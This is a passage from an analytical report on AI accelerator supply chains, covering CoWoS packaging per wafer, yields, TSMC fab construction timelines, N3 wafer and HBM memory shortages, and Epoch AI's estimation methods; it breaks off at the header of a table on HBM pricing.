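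A wafer spends a long time in the factory, so the calculation depends partly on when it is counted. Epoch AI counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes it, because the supply estimate is based on TSMC's revenue, which TSMC records when it ships wafers. It counts a CoWoS wafer when the chip enters the packaging line, because the supply estimate measures packaging capacity, which the chip occupies from then on. Counting both from the same moment would compare demand for one of them with the wrong months of supply.

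Lags have a larger effect on quarterly figures. If sales are even over a 13-week quarter and packaging starts eight weeks before sale, the chips sold in the first eight weeks, or 62% of the quarter's sales, entered packaging in the previous quarter. Epoch AI rounds this share up to two-thirds. For logic, it uses 10/13, or 77%. When sales are growing fast, an error of a few weeks in the lag can make a quarter wrongly appear short of capacity.

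Sales figures also exclude chips that a designer has paid for but not yet sold. Epoch AI estimates the number of these chips by dividing the value of Nvidia's and AMD's inventories by the estimated production cost of a chip. Unfinished chips require another assumption, because some are bare logic dies and others are already in packaging. Packaging and final testing take up most of the time between a finished logic wafer and a finished accelerator, so Epoch AI assumes that about 70% (range 55% to 82%) of Nvidia's unfinished chips have already used CoWoS capacity and memory.

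Google's and Amazon's balance sheets don't show this stock, because outside partners handle the manufacturing. Epoch AI extrapolates their production into early 2026 instead. It doesn't estimate the raw materials held for them and says it probably understates their memory use as a result.

### Larger packages

Fewer interposers fit on a wafer when the package is larger, as in Nvidia's last two generations. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100 has one logic die of 814 mm² with six positions for memory stacks around it. With the same clearance as for the B200, its interposer is about 50 by 35 mm, and 28 fit on a wafer.

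Switching a packaging line from H100s to B200s cuts the number of accelerators per wafer from 28 to 16, a 43% drop. Each B200 has two large logic dies, though, so the computing silicon on a full CoWoS wafer rises from about 22,800 mm² to 25,600 mm². Before Blackwell went on sale, TrendForce predicted that its larger interposers would use up more CoWoS capacity.

The 5.5-reticle packages that entered volume production in 2026 continue the trend, with about nine fitting on a wafer if they are roughly square. If all of TSMC's output moved from 3.5 to 5.5 reticles in a year when its CoWoS capacity grew by 80%, the number of accelerators would rise by only about 1%. The total interposer area, and with it the room for logic and memory, would rise by about 60%. In practice, designers change over at different times and some keep smaller packages, so the number of accelerators grows faster than in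 this example but still more slowly than the number of wafers.

TSMC plans to produce 14-reticle packages in 2028, each with about 10 large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). At most three of these packages fit on a 300 mm wafer in a regular grid. Together they hold about 30 logic dies, nearly as many as the 32 on a wafer of B200s, but the number of accelerators per wafer would fall from 16 to three.

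The number of accelerators is a poor measure of growth in computing power when package sizes are changing. The number of logic dies or the area of computing silicon is a better measure, but neither accounts for the improvement from newer process nodes, which put more transistors into the same area.

Large rectangular interposers also waste much of a round wafer. TrendForce reports a comparison by Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker developing packaging on square panels. Only four eight-reticle interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer, but nine fit on a panel 300 mm on each side, which has just 27% more area. If packagers adopt panels, a monthly total that counts wafers and panels together will be almost meaningless.

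### Yield and the cost of a failed package

Epoch AI's B200 cost model uses a packaging yield between 65% and 95%. Epoch AI is more optimistic about yields in its newer methodology. It reports that CoWoS-L yields were low at first, that a change to a mask (the pattern used to print a layer of a chip) had solved the problem by late 2024, and that yields kept improving in 2025.

Focus Taiwan reported in May 2026 that TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages had a yield above 98%. In August, according to TrendForce, TSMC's packaging vice president Jun He said yields were consistently above 98% across several customers' AI products and reached 99% in some cases. The August statement is stronger evidence because it covers several products in volume production, although it still comes from TSMC. Neither report specifies whether its figures cover only the steps on the wafer or everything through final testing.

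If the figures are right, better packaging yield can add little more output. Raising yield from 80% to 98% adds 22.5% to the output of the same wafers, but raising it from 98% to 100% adds only 2%. Future growth in CoWoS output will have to come almost entirely from more wafers or better use of each wafer's area.

A failed B200 package wastes two good logic dies and eight stacks of memory. At Epoch AI's prices, the memory costs about $2,900 and the dies about $900, so each failure wastes roughly $3,800 of parts, plus the packaging work. At an 80% yield, one package fails for every four that work, which adds $950 in wasted parts to the cost of each good accelerator. At a 98% yield, the added cost is less than $80.

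High yields are harder to maintain in packages with more parts. If each logic die and memory stack bonds correctly 99.5% of the time (an invented figure) and failures are independent, about 95% of packages with 10 parts, like the B200, will work. For a 14-reticle package with 30 parts, the share falls to 86%. Reaching 98% with 30 parts would require each bond to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. TSMC's record with 5.5-reticle packages is encouraging, but it would be optimistic to assume the same yield in the first year of a package more than twice as large.

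Competitors may also have lower yields. Focus Taiwan mentions reports of yields of about 90% for EMIB-T, Intel's rival packaging technology. At that rate, each working accelerator uses up about 9% more logic dies and memory than at 98%. Moving work to a packager with lower yields can therefore ease a packaging shortage while worsening a memory shortage.

### Why published ratios can be lower

Dividing a forecast of chips by a forecast of wafers often gives far fewer accelerators per wafer than the formulas do. Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would use 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and ship 5.4 million chips, SemiMedia reported in July 2025. That is about nine chips per wafer, whereas the formulas give 15 working B200s. Some of the wafers were for other products, including Nvidia's Vera processor, and chips that enter packaging late in 2026 reach customers in 2027. Multiplying all 595,000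 wafers by 15 would give nearly 9 million accelerators, about two-thirds more than the bank expected.

The gap is even wider for logic. Chiam and colleagues estimated that moving a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, or 6.4 per wafer. Like the B200, Rubin has two very large logic dies, so using the B200's values would give nearly 18 per wafer. Even a die yield of 40% would give about 12.

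They don't explain the conversion, but they note that a Rubin system also uses N3 for its Vera processors and network switches. If their estimate includes the wafers for those chips, it describes how many complete systems the wafers can support, which matters more to a data centre operator than the number of GPU dies. An N3 estimate that leaves out the supporting chips could be too high by a factor of two or more for Nvidia. Their equivalent figure for Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 14 per wafer.

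### Testing the method on 2025

The table compares Epoch AI's calculated CoWoS wafer counts for each designer with estimates from other sources. The Morgan Stanley figures come from the bank's table of CoWoS demand. The KeyBanc figure is calculated from the forecast in Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units* that Nvidia's CoWoS capacity will rise 76% to 650,000 wafers in 2026.

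| Designer and year | Epoch AI | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | JP Morgan 192,000; Morgan Stanley 200,000 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 | KeyBanc 369,000; Morgan Stanley 425,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | JP Morgan 45,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | JP Morgan 52,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | JP Morgan 70,000, for Broadcom |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | Global Semi Research 80,000; JP Morgan 96,000, for Broadcom |

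The estimates for Nvidia and AMD are within 10% of Epoch AI's, except Morgan Stanley's for Nvidia in 2025, which is 13% higher. Global Semi Research's 2025 estimate for Google alone is almost the same as Epoch AI's, so the gap between Epoch AI's figure and JP Morgan's that year probably comes from other Broadcom customers in JP Morgan's figure. But the gap was larger in 2024, so their growth rates also differ. Epoch AI's estimate of wafers for Google rose 59% in 2025, while JP Morgan's for Broadcom rose 37%.

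How strongly this agreement supports the estimate depends on how the other estimators arrived at their numbers. Suppose two analysts both start from Nvidia's sales and assume 16 packages per wafer. If the true number is 14, both will underestimate the wafers by the same proportion and still agree. Their agreement would support the estimate of chips sold, but not the assumed number of packages per wafer.

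An estimate based on reports from packagers and their suppliers would be a much better test, because it wouldn't depend on the number of packages per wafer. JP Morgan's method is unknown, so its agreement with Epoch AI could be strong or weak evidence. Morgan Stanley relies on supply-chain checks, which makes its higher figure for Nvidia more interesting than the closer matches. If each wafer yielded an eighth fewer packages than Epoch AI assumes, Epoch AI's figure would rise to about 431,000 wafers, close to Morgan Stanley's 425,000. Morgan Stanley may also have counted wafers that Nvidia reserved but didn't use that year. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

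Comparisons of market share have a similar weakness. SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, puts AMD at 8% of CoWoS demand and Google at 13%, while Epoch AI puts them at 8.6% and about 13%. But SemiWiki is also one of Epoch AI's sources for total CoWoS capacity, so both sets of percentages may be calculated from the same total.

Analysts can also check chip estimates against memory purchases and production costs, which don't depend on packages per wafer in the same way. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia bought 68% of all HBM by value in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 69%. Their respective estimates are 10% and 7% for AMD, and 8% and 6% for Amazon. Epoch AI also tested its cost model on Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of H20 chips that export controls had blocked. Dividing the write-down by the estimated cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports.

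Epoch AI estimates its uncertainty by running the calculation 10,000 times with different values for yields, package counts, prices and lags, and reports the range that contains 90% of the results. In its shorter analysis, it describes drawing each value independently, so errors tend to cancel out. For example, a run with too high a yield may also have too few packages per wafer. If the analysts' reports behind several assumptions are wrong in the same direction, the true uncertainty is wider than the published range.

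## From announcement to working production lines

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory generally takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". At that pace, a plant that TSMC starts in December 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. The supply of accelerators in 2027 and 2028 therefore depends on plants that were already under construction in 2026 and on how much more TSMC can get out of its existing ones.

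### From permits to full output

A chip factory starts with a site, which needs permits and large supplies of electricity and water. Builders then put up the shell, which is stiff enough to keep vibration away from the machines. Inside it they fit out the cleanroom, a production floor with heavily filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a die. The owner orders the production machines, called tools, during construction but can install them only once the cleanroom is ready.

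Once technicians have installed the tools, TSMC runs test wafers until the defect rate is close to that of its other plants. Customers also check that chips from the new line perform as well as chips from the old one. This qualification is hard to speed up. In one common reliability test, chips run at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and extra staff can't shorten the test.

TSMC doesn't publish a standard duration for each stage, but in 2026 its Arizona site had plants at most of these stages. The Arizona durations below combine dates from TSMC's January earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), its October call, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

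| Stage | Duration | Where it can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | About six months from permit applications to site preparation (fourth Arizona plant) | Permits, power and water connections |
| Shell and cleanroom | About 20 months or more from the start of construction to the first tools (third Arizona plant) | Shortages of builders, changes of design |
| Tool delivery | Seven to nine months for packaging tools | Late orders, suppliers with full order books |
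| Installation and qualification | Nine to twelve months from the first tools to volume production (second Arizona plant) | Too few specialist installers, low early yields |
| Ramp | One to two years | Yields, weak demand |

The stages overlap, so their durations can't be added to get the total time. There can also be gaps between stages. The second Arizona plant's building was complete by January 2026, but tools didn't start moving in until the fourth quarter, at least eight months later. TSMC did not explain the wait on its calls. It may have been finishing the cleanroom, waiting for tools or simply keeping to its original plan. A finished building can be well over a year from volume production. Tools are due at the third plant in September 2027. If the third plant takes as long as the second to go from tool move-in to volume production, it will start volume production in mid-2028 at the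 earliest.

"Volume production" is only the start of the ramp, and significant sales can come months later. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC attributed 74% of its wafer revenue to advanced nodes, but N3, N5 and N7 accounted for all of that, leaving next to nothing for N2. N2's share of wafer revenue was 3% in the second quarter and 8% in the third. TSMC's inventory grew from 74 days at the end of 2025 to 87 days in mid-2026, largely because of N2 wafers. New N3 plants should ramp faster, since TSMC has been making N3 chips since late 2022, but a forecast that assumes full supply from the first day of volume production will still be far too early.

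### Why money adds little in the short run

TSMC can easily afford to build more. In the third quarter of 2026 its operations generated about NT$920 billion in cash, more than twice the NT$443 billion it spent on plant and equipment. It also held cash and securities worth about $126 billion.

TSMC has been slow to spend its 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion. Its capital expenditure was $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters, a total of $40.6 billion. To reach the bottom of the range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 24% more than in the biggest of those quarters. A shortfall would be hard to blame on a lack of funds, but it wouldn't prove that buildings or tools were late, because the timing of payments also matters.

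Cleanroom space is a tighter limit than tools, because suppliers can deliver many tools within a year, while a new building takes two to three. With extra money in late 2026, TSMC could therefore equip space it has already built or will finish soon, but it couldn't add much more space before 2028 or 2029. When a JPMorgan analyst suggested in April that cleanroom space was limiting TSMC, Wei replied that the company was speeding up both cleanroom construction and tool purchases.

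TSMC is also closing two old factories, one for 6-inch wafers and one for 8-inch wafers, so it can use their space to support leading-edge products. Weak demand for many older kinds of chip makes the decision easier, but TSMC would have less reason to close the factories if it had spare cleanrooms.

Electricity could become another physical limit. Wei said in January, when asked about power for data centres, that he worried first about whether Taiwan would have enough electricity for TSMC to expand its factories there.

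The budget also overstates the growth in capacity. It is 47–56% higher than the $40.9 billion TSMC spent in 2025, but each unit of capacity now costs more. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said in January that equipping a line for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost more again for A14, the node after N2. For the same reason, capacity may grow less than spending from 2026 to 2028, when TSMC expects to spend significantly more than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

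### Waiting for tools

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of N5, N3 and N2 chips. It sold 44 in 2024, and TSMC competes for each year's supply with Samsung, Intel and the memory makers.

TSMC has played down the risk of a tool shortage. When a Morgan Stanley analyst raised EUV supply in April, Wei said he was very happy with suppliers' support. In July, Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion plans. By October, he acknowledged that tool supply was tight but said TSMC had prepared well in advance with its suppliers. The October statement is the most believable of the three because TSMC's customers already fear shortages, so the company has little reason to invent one.

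ASML plans to expand its production of EUV machines for 2028, according to the same Morgan Stanley analyst. The additional machines will come too late for any plant opening in 2027. TSMC can do without High-NA EUV machines, ASML's newest and most expensive generation, until 2030, when TSMC plans to adopt them.

Packaging tools arrive sooner, but in July TSMC's delay in dividing up its orders was raising fears of late deliveries, Chen reported. An October headline in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described lead times as "stretching" to eight months. That is within the July range of seven to nine months, so it does not necessarily mean that lead times had grown.

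Given the lead time, and assuming that installation and testing take three months, which is a guess, TSMC had to order a machine between July and September 2026 to have it running at the start of July 2027. For a machine that starts up in December 2027, it could wait until between December 2026 and February 2027. The delay in July therefore threatened output in the middle of 2027 much more than the target of 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month, which TSMC could still reach by the end of the year. But machines that start in December come too late for that year's accelerator sales, so TSMC could hit the capacity target and still supply fewer accelerators in 2027 than forecasters expect.

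### Plants with dates

*台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported from the October call that TSMC had "nearly 20" plants under construction, which matches its 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. TSMC has said only that most of them will come over the next several years, but it has been more specific about N3. The table gives the status of its new N3 plants, according to 张's transcript of the same call.

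| N3 plant | Status in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new plant | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Building finished, tools moving in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new plant | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | Proceeding as planned | 2028 |

These plants will add little to the supply of accelerators sold in 2027. Accelerators are sold 10 to 16 weeks after their logic wafers are finished, so TSMC has to finish a wafer by September or October for it to count towards that year. The first Tainan plant may contribute a little, but the Arizona plant will contribute almost nothing until 2028. TSMC has not given the planned wafer output of either plant.

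The time between TSMC's announcement of a plant and production is often shorter than Wei's rule allows. In October 2026, TSMC announced the second new Tainan plant, with production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. The first was nine to fourteen months from volume production when Wei described it in April, so TSMC must have started work on it well before then. TSMC may also have started early on the second, or it may be putting N3 into a building planned for something else.

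A company can start building a plant before deciding what to make there. Construction of TSMC's Japanese plant had already started in January 2026, but the company said that the technology and schedule would depend on customers' needs and market conditions. By April it had chosen N3 and set 2028 as the target. A firm date requires that choice, because nobody can order the right tools until the company has chosen the technology.

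TSMC has also published growth rates for whole nodes. A Goldman Sachs analyst said on TSMC's July call that the company's spring technology symposium had shown N2-family capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and N3 and N5 capacity together by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that the numbers were now bigger. In October he said that annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027. Doubling N2 capacity adds fewer wafers than doubling N3 capacity would, because N2 is starting from a smaller base.

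### Money without dates

TSMC has given no firm schedule for the additional $100 billion it pledged to Arizona in July. The money is for packaging plants and for logic plants making chips at N2 and newer nodes. Wei said it would probably pay for "four or more" plants in total.

TSMC has since started building part of what it pledged. It broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant on 4 December 2026 but has given no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). By Wei's rule, the plant's first wafers would come between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. The final size of the site is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a range from six logic plants to more than ten.

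Coverage of the ceremony also showed how easily a pledge can be counted twice. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion, Pledges Another $100 Billion* (Levytam, 2026) presented the $100 billion as a new announcement by Wei, which would have raised TSMC's planned investment in Arizona to $365 billion. But EconoTimes still put the total at $265 billion that week, and its article on the schedule for the fifth plant traced the $100 billion to the July announcement, so it is almost certainly the same money.

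TSMC's plans for Texas are at an even earlier stage. It has sent teams there to evaluate sites. In November, 三立新聞網's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州* reported that TSMC had applied for property-tax relief for a possible plant that would make chips at N2 or a newer node.

TSMC is also in talks about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas. It first acknowledged the talks publicly on 15 October (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*). *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) puts the site northwest of Houston and the cost of the first phase at more than $16.8 billion. Intel joined the project in April, but a SpaceX filing leaves specific projects, timelines and spending commitments to later negotiations.

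The two sides don't agree in public on who would run Terafab. Musk said on 7 October that his companies would build and operate it and that TSMC might sublease part of it. Eight days later Wei said any plant involving TSMC "has to be run by TSMC". The positions are compatible if TSMC runs only the part it leases. Such a deal could give TSMC cleanroom space, which is what it lacks most, without TSMC having to build it. TSMC would still have to find tools, install them and qualify the line. Until there is an agreement, Terafab shouldn't count towards TSMC's capacity.

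### Getting more from existing plants

TSMC has faster ways to increase wafer output than building new fabs. One is to convert N5 tools to N3, which it is doing in Tainan. The two nodes use many of the same kinds of machine, including EUV lithography, so TSMC can adapt much of an existing line and add only the missing equipment. The cleanroom and experienced staff are already in place.

Converting an N5 line to N3 removes its N5 wafers from supply, and the line then produces fewer wafers than before because each N3 wafer takes more processing. Conversion can help or hurt accelerator supply, since it adds capacity for N3 chips such as Nvidia's Rubin but removes capacity for N5 chips such as the B200. An analyst who adds the converted N3 wafers to a forecast has to subtract the lost N5 wafers.

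Another method is to share work between plants. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and many of them, such as making the upper layers of wiring, don't need the newest machines. A plant with spare time on the right tools can do those steps for a busier one. TSMC describes this as "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3. It hasn't said how many wafers the arrangement adds.

TSMC can also run its lines above their nameplate capacity. A nameplate figure allows for maintenance, breakdowns and the time a machine spends on each wafer. If engineers shorten any of these, the same equipment produces more wafers. Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's factories had improved productivity by 1–2%, which he described as free. TechNode's sources estimated 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month for the second quarter of 2026, so a 1–2% gain would add 1,600 to 3,500 wafers a month.

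TSMC's sales suggest that existing plants can add a lot of output. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion, and N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 28% to 33%. If wafers made up the same proportion of total revenue in both quarters, N3 sales rose by 63% before any of the four plants in the table had opened. Higher prices may explain some of that growth, but even if TSMC had already imposed the full 15% increase that industry insiders expected for the second half of the year, it would have sold about 40% more N3 wafers.

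Conversion can't account for all of this growth. N5 sales, calculated the same way, rose by about 11% over the same period, so either TSMC had converted only a modest share of its N5 tools or higher N5 prices offset the lost output. Tools that TSMC had recently added to its existing N3 plants probably explain part of the growth. A forecast for 2026 based only on newly opened plants would have missed nearly all of the growth.

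These methods can't produce the same growth every year. TSMC has a limited number of N5 tools to convert and still needs many of them for N5 customers. Spare machine time at N7 will run out too. The new plants therefore matter more for 2028 than for 2026 or 2027.

### The record of American plants

The worst recent delays have been in the United States. The dates below come from the companies, except for Samsung's later target, which the US Commerce Department published with its funding agreement.

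| Plant | Original target for production | Later targets |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona plant | 2024 (set in 2020) | 2025 (set in 2023); started in the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| TSMC, second Arizona plant | 2026 (set in 2022) | 2027 or 2028 (set in January 2024); second half of 2027 (set in January 2026); third quarter of 2027 (set in October 2026) |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 (set in 2021) | 2026 (set in 2024) |
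| Intel, first Ohio plant | 2025 (set in 2022) | 2030 or 2031 (set in 2025) |

Whether a plant is early or late depends on which target it is compared with. In October, TSMC described its second Arizona plant as slightly ahead of plan. It was ahead of the January target but at least half a year behind the target from 2022. The first plant met its original target of 2024, although TSMC had earlier warned of a delay to 2025.

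American construction is slow on average, too. In a 2021 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, John VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to production for chip factories around the world. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days for plants of the 1990s to 918 days for those of the 2010s, when Taiwan's average was about 640 days. VerWey emphasised permits and regulation as a reason for the difference. The most advanced factories take longer than these averages, which cover many kinds of plant. TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three years.

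The longest delays in the table arose because Intel and Samsung announced plants before they had enough orders to fill them, not because of regulation. Intel said in 2025 that it was slowing construction in Ohio to match demand and manage its capital. It had few outside customers for its leading-edge chips, so a finished plant would have lost money. Samsung had a similar problem in Taylor until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for chips to be made there.

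TSMC's second Arizona plant fits this explanation particularly well because its schedule moved in both directions while the site, the company and the permit rules stayed the same. TSMC postponed the plant in early 2024 and brought it forward again once American AI customers were asking for more capacity.

Orders alone aren't enough, however. TSMC's first Arizona plant had customers waiting, but in 2023 TSMC expected a delay, which it attributed to a shortage of workers skilled in installing chipmaking tools. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. In April 2026 Wei said that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and had "much more confidence than last year" in its progress there.

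Four plants are too few to measure how much each cause matters, but the delays suggest checking whether customers have committed to the output, whether the owner has experienced staff on site, and whether the process already runs well elsewhere. TSMC's new Tainan plants meet all three conditions, so their dates are the most credible. The second Arizona plant now comes close, with tools arriving and an experienced team next door. The Japanese plant is the least certain of the four, because TSMC's existing factory there makes much older kinds of chip and the staff will be learning N3 in a new building.

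## Which input limits output

Memory replaced packaging as the limit on accelerator output during 2025, and N3 wafers then ran short in 2026. By late 2026 all three inputs were short, so it was hard to tell which one limited output, and well-informed people disagreed.

### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

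TSMC added packaging lines faster than the four designers could fill them. According to Epoch AI's figures, CoWoS capacity rose by nearly 60% between the first and last quarters of 2025, while the number of wafers the four used rose by about 35%.

Memory is the most likely reason they didn't use more. Nvidia's use of HBM nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, as it moved from Hopper chips to the B300, which needs more memory. The world HBM market only doubled, so Nvidia's share rose from 46% to 69%. Memory might have limited output sooner if the United States had not restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, because the restrictions left more HBM for American designers.

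Logic wafers were a much smaller constraint. The four designers used about 10% of the world's N5 and N3 wafers in 2025, up from 7% in 2024.

These shares indicate how much extra supply could come from other buyers, which is not quite the same as how scarce an input is. Four companies already take 97% of the HBM, so they can gain almost nothing by outbidding other buyers, and making more accelerators requires more HBM production. Because the same companies take only 10% of the logic wafers, they can get more by outbidding phone makers, as long as the supplier agrees to reassign the wafers.

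Epoch AI has published two sets of annual shares for 2025.

| Input | Shorter analysis | Methodology |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | Over 90% | About 87% |
| HBM | Over 90% | About 90% |
| Advanced logic | About 12% | About 10% |

Neither the methodology nor the shorter Epoch AI analysis is dated. The methodology uses AMD's accounts for the end of March 2026, so it was written in spring 2026 or later. The shorter analysis uses annual accounts for 2025, so it was written in early 2026 at the earliest. The shorter analysis compares the designers' use with supply from an earlier twelve-month period, when supply was smaller. For logic, 12% of its 3.2–3.5 million wafers is 384,000 to 420,000, while 10% of the methodology's 3.8 million is 383,000. The two agree fairly well on how many logic wafers accelerators used and differ mainly on the total number of wafers.

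### What the unattributed remainder can show

In the methodology's estimates, about 13% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, or some 84,000 wafers, did not go to any of the four designers. Besides any idle capacity, this remainder includes wafers for designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, stock held by manufacturing partners, and errors in the estimates.

Some of the annual remainder is probably real. In Epoch AI's simulations, the four designers' annual use almost never exceeded the CoWoS supply and exceeded the HBM supply only about 5% of the time. Quarterly estimates are less reliable because they depend heavily on the assumed lags. A remainder of zero wouldn't prove that every line was full.

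Large changes in the remainder can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers outside the four took 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were then stockpiling memory before the American controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks to them in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. The remainder fell to 15% in the following quarter.

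Comparing the unattributed amounts of two inputs gives a better idea of which one limited output. In the last quarter of 2025, about 32,000 CoWoS wafers were unattributed, enough for roughly 500,000 B200 packages. The unattributed HBM was worth about $340 million, enough for only 120,000 B200s at $15 per gigabyte. Even if all of those wafers had been idle, most could not have become accelerators for lack of memory. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI assigns much of Nvidia's year-end stock to that quarter, and a different assumption would leave more HBM unattributed.

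### Why a tenth of logic became a shortage

The 10% figure combines two nodes, N5 and N3. Most accelerators sold in 2025 used N5, and Epoch AI estimates that world output that year was about 2.4 million N5-class wafers and 1.4 million N3-class wafers. In 2026 accelerator demand began shifting to N3, the node with the smaller output. Nvidia started moving to it with Rubin and Amazon with Trainium3, while Google greatly increased production of its N3-based TPUs. AMD was already using N3.

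Accelerators began using N3, the smaller pool, while phone and PC chips still occupied it. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel make such chips on N3, and TrendForce (2026) noted in April that high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved off it in large numbers.

Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include AI accelerators and the processors, network switches and chips that drive optical cables used with them.

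These percentages can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 10%. Epoch AI counts only four designers' accelerators, as a share of two nodes, while Chiam and colleagues count every AI-related chip, as a share of one node. Much of the apparent sixfold jump in a year comes from this difference in definition.

Under the forecast, other customers' share of N3 would fall from about 40% to 14% in 2027. If total output stayed the same, they would get nearly two-thirds fewer wafers. Part of this drop is voluntary, since phone makers had already planned to move to N2, but Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up the move. Chen reported in September that N2 was also in short supply, so it offers only limited relief.

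TSMC was slow to react to the AI boom. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the boom began. According to 张's transcript, Wei said in October that TSMC usually didn't add capacity to a node once it had reached its target. That practice worked against N3. TSMC is now making an exception by building new N3 plants, but they open too late to help much before 2028.

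### Taking wafers from phones

Until then, additional N3 wafers for AI have to come mainly from existing lines or from other customers. The table gives Chiam and colleagues' March estimates for reassigning smartphone wafers in 2026. Each row shows two alternatives because a wafer used for one chip can't be used for the other.

| Share of smartphone wafers reassigned | Wafers freed | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra seventh-generation TPUs |
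|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

Phone makers had placed orders expecting sales to grow by a few per cent. Chiam and colleagues already saw signs of a fall of more than 10%, because expensive memory was pushing up the price of phones.

TSMC's results give mixed evidence of such a fall. Its smartphone revenue dropped 4% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose 10% in the third. Some of that growth probably came from N2 chips, so phone makers may still have given up N3 wafers. According to Chen, Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September, while Amazon's chip unit had obtained more N3 wafers.

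Freed wafers are useful only if designers can get memory to go with them. Each Rubin needs 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, in eight stacks, so the 700,000 extra Rubins would need 5.6 million stacks. Those stacks are hard to find because of the same memory shortage that frees the logic wafers by reducing demand for phones.

### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

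HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues. This is partly because each die has thousands of electrical connections running vertically through the silicon, as well as circuits for a very wide data link, and both take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells.

Stacking adds further losses because a single bad layer or bond can ruin a whole stack of otherwise good dies. If, for illustration, each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, 89% of 12-high stacks work, compared with 92% of eight-high stacks. Amazon's Trainium3 and one of Google's upcoming TPUs are both moving from eight layers to twelve.

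Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise again with its successor, HBM4E. A memory maker that uses the same number of wafers for HBM each year may therefore produce fewer gigabytes.

Speed requirements reduce the supply further, because customers can't use working stacks that run slower than they need. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second per connection. In March, SK Hynix and Samsung were struggling to reach that speed with acceptable yields, and Micron was behind them. Nvidia later cut the memory bandwidth of its Rubin systems by 13% so that more memory would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). A buyer can thus increase its supply by accepting slower parts, without new production lines.

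### Why high prices can discourage HBM production

A memory maker can use a DRAM wafer for HBM or for ordinary memory. If HBM gives a third as many gigabytes per wafer, it has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue. The table applies this rule to three HBM prices. The first is Epoch AI's central price for the B200's memory. The other two come from *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026), which cites a Korea Economic Daily report that the price of a 36-gigabyte stack could rise from $600 to $1,300.

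| Memory | HBM price per gigabyte | Area compared with ordinary DRAM | Ordinary DRAM price that gives equal revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
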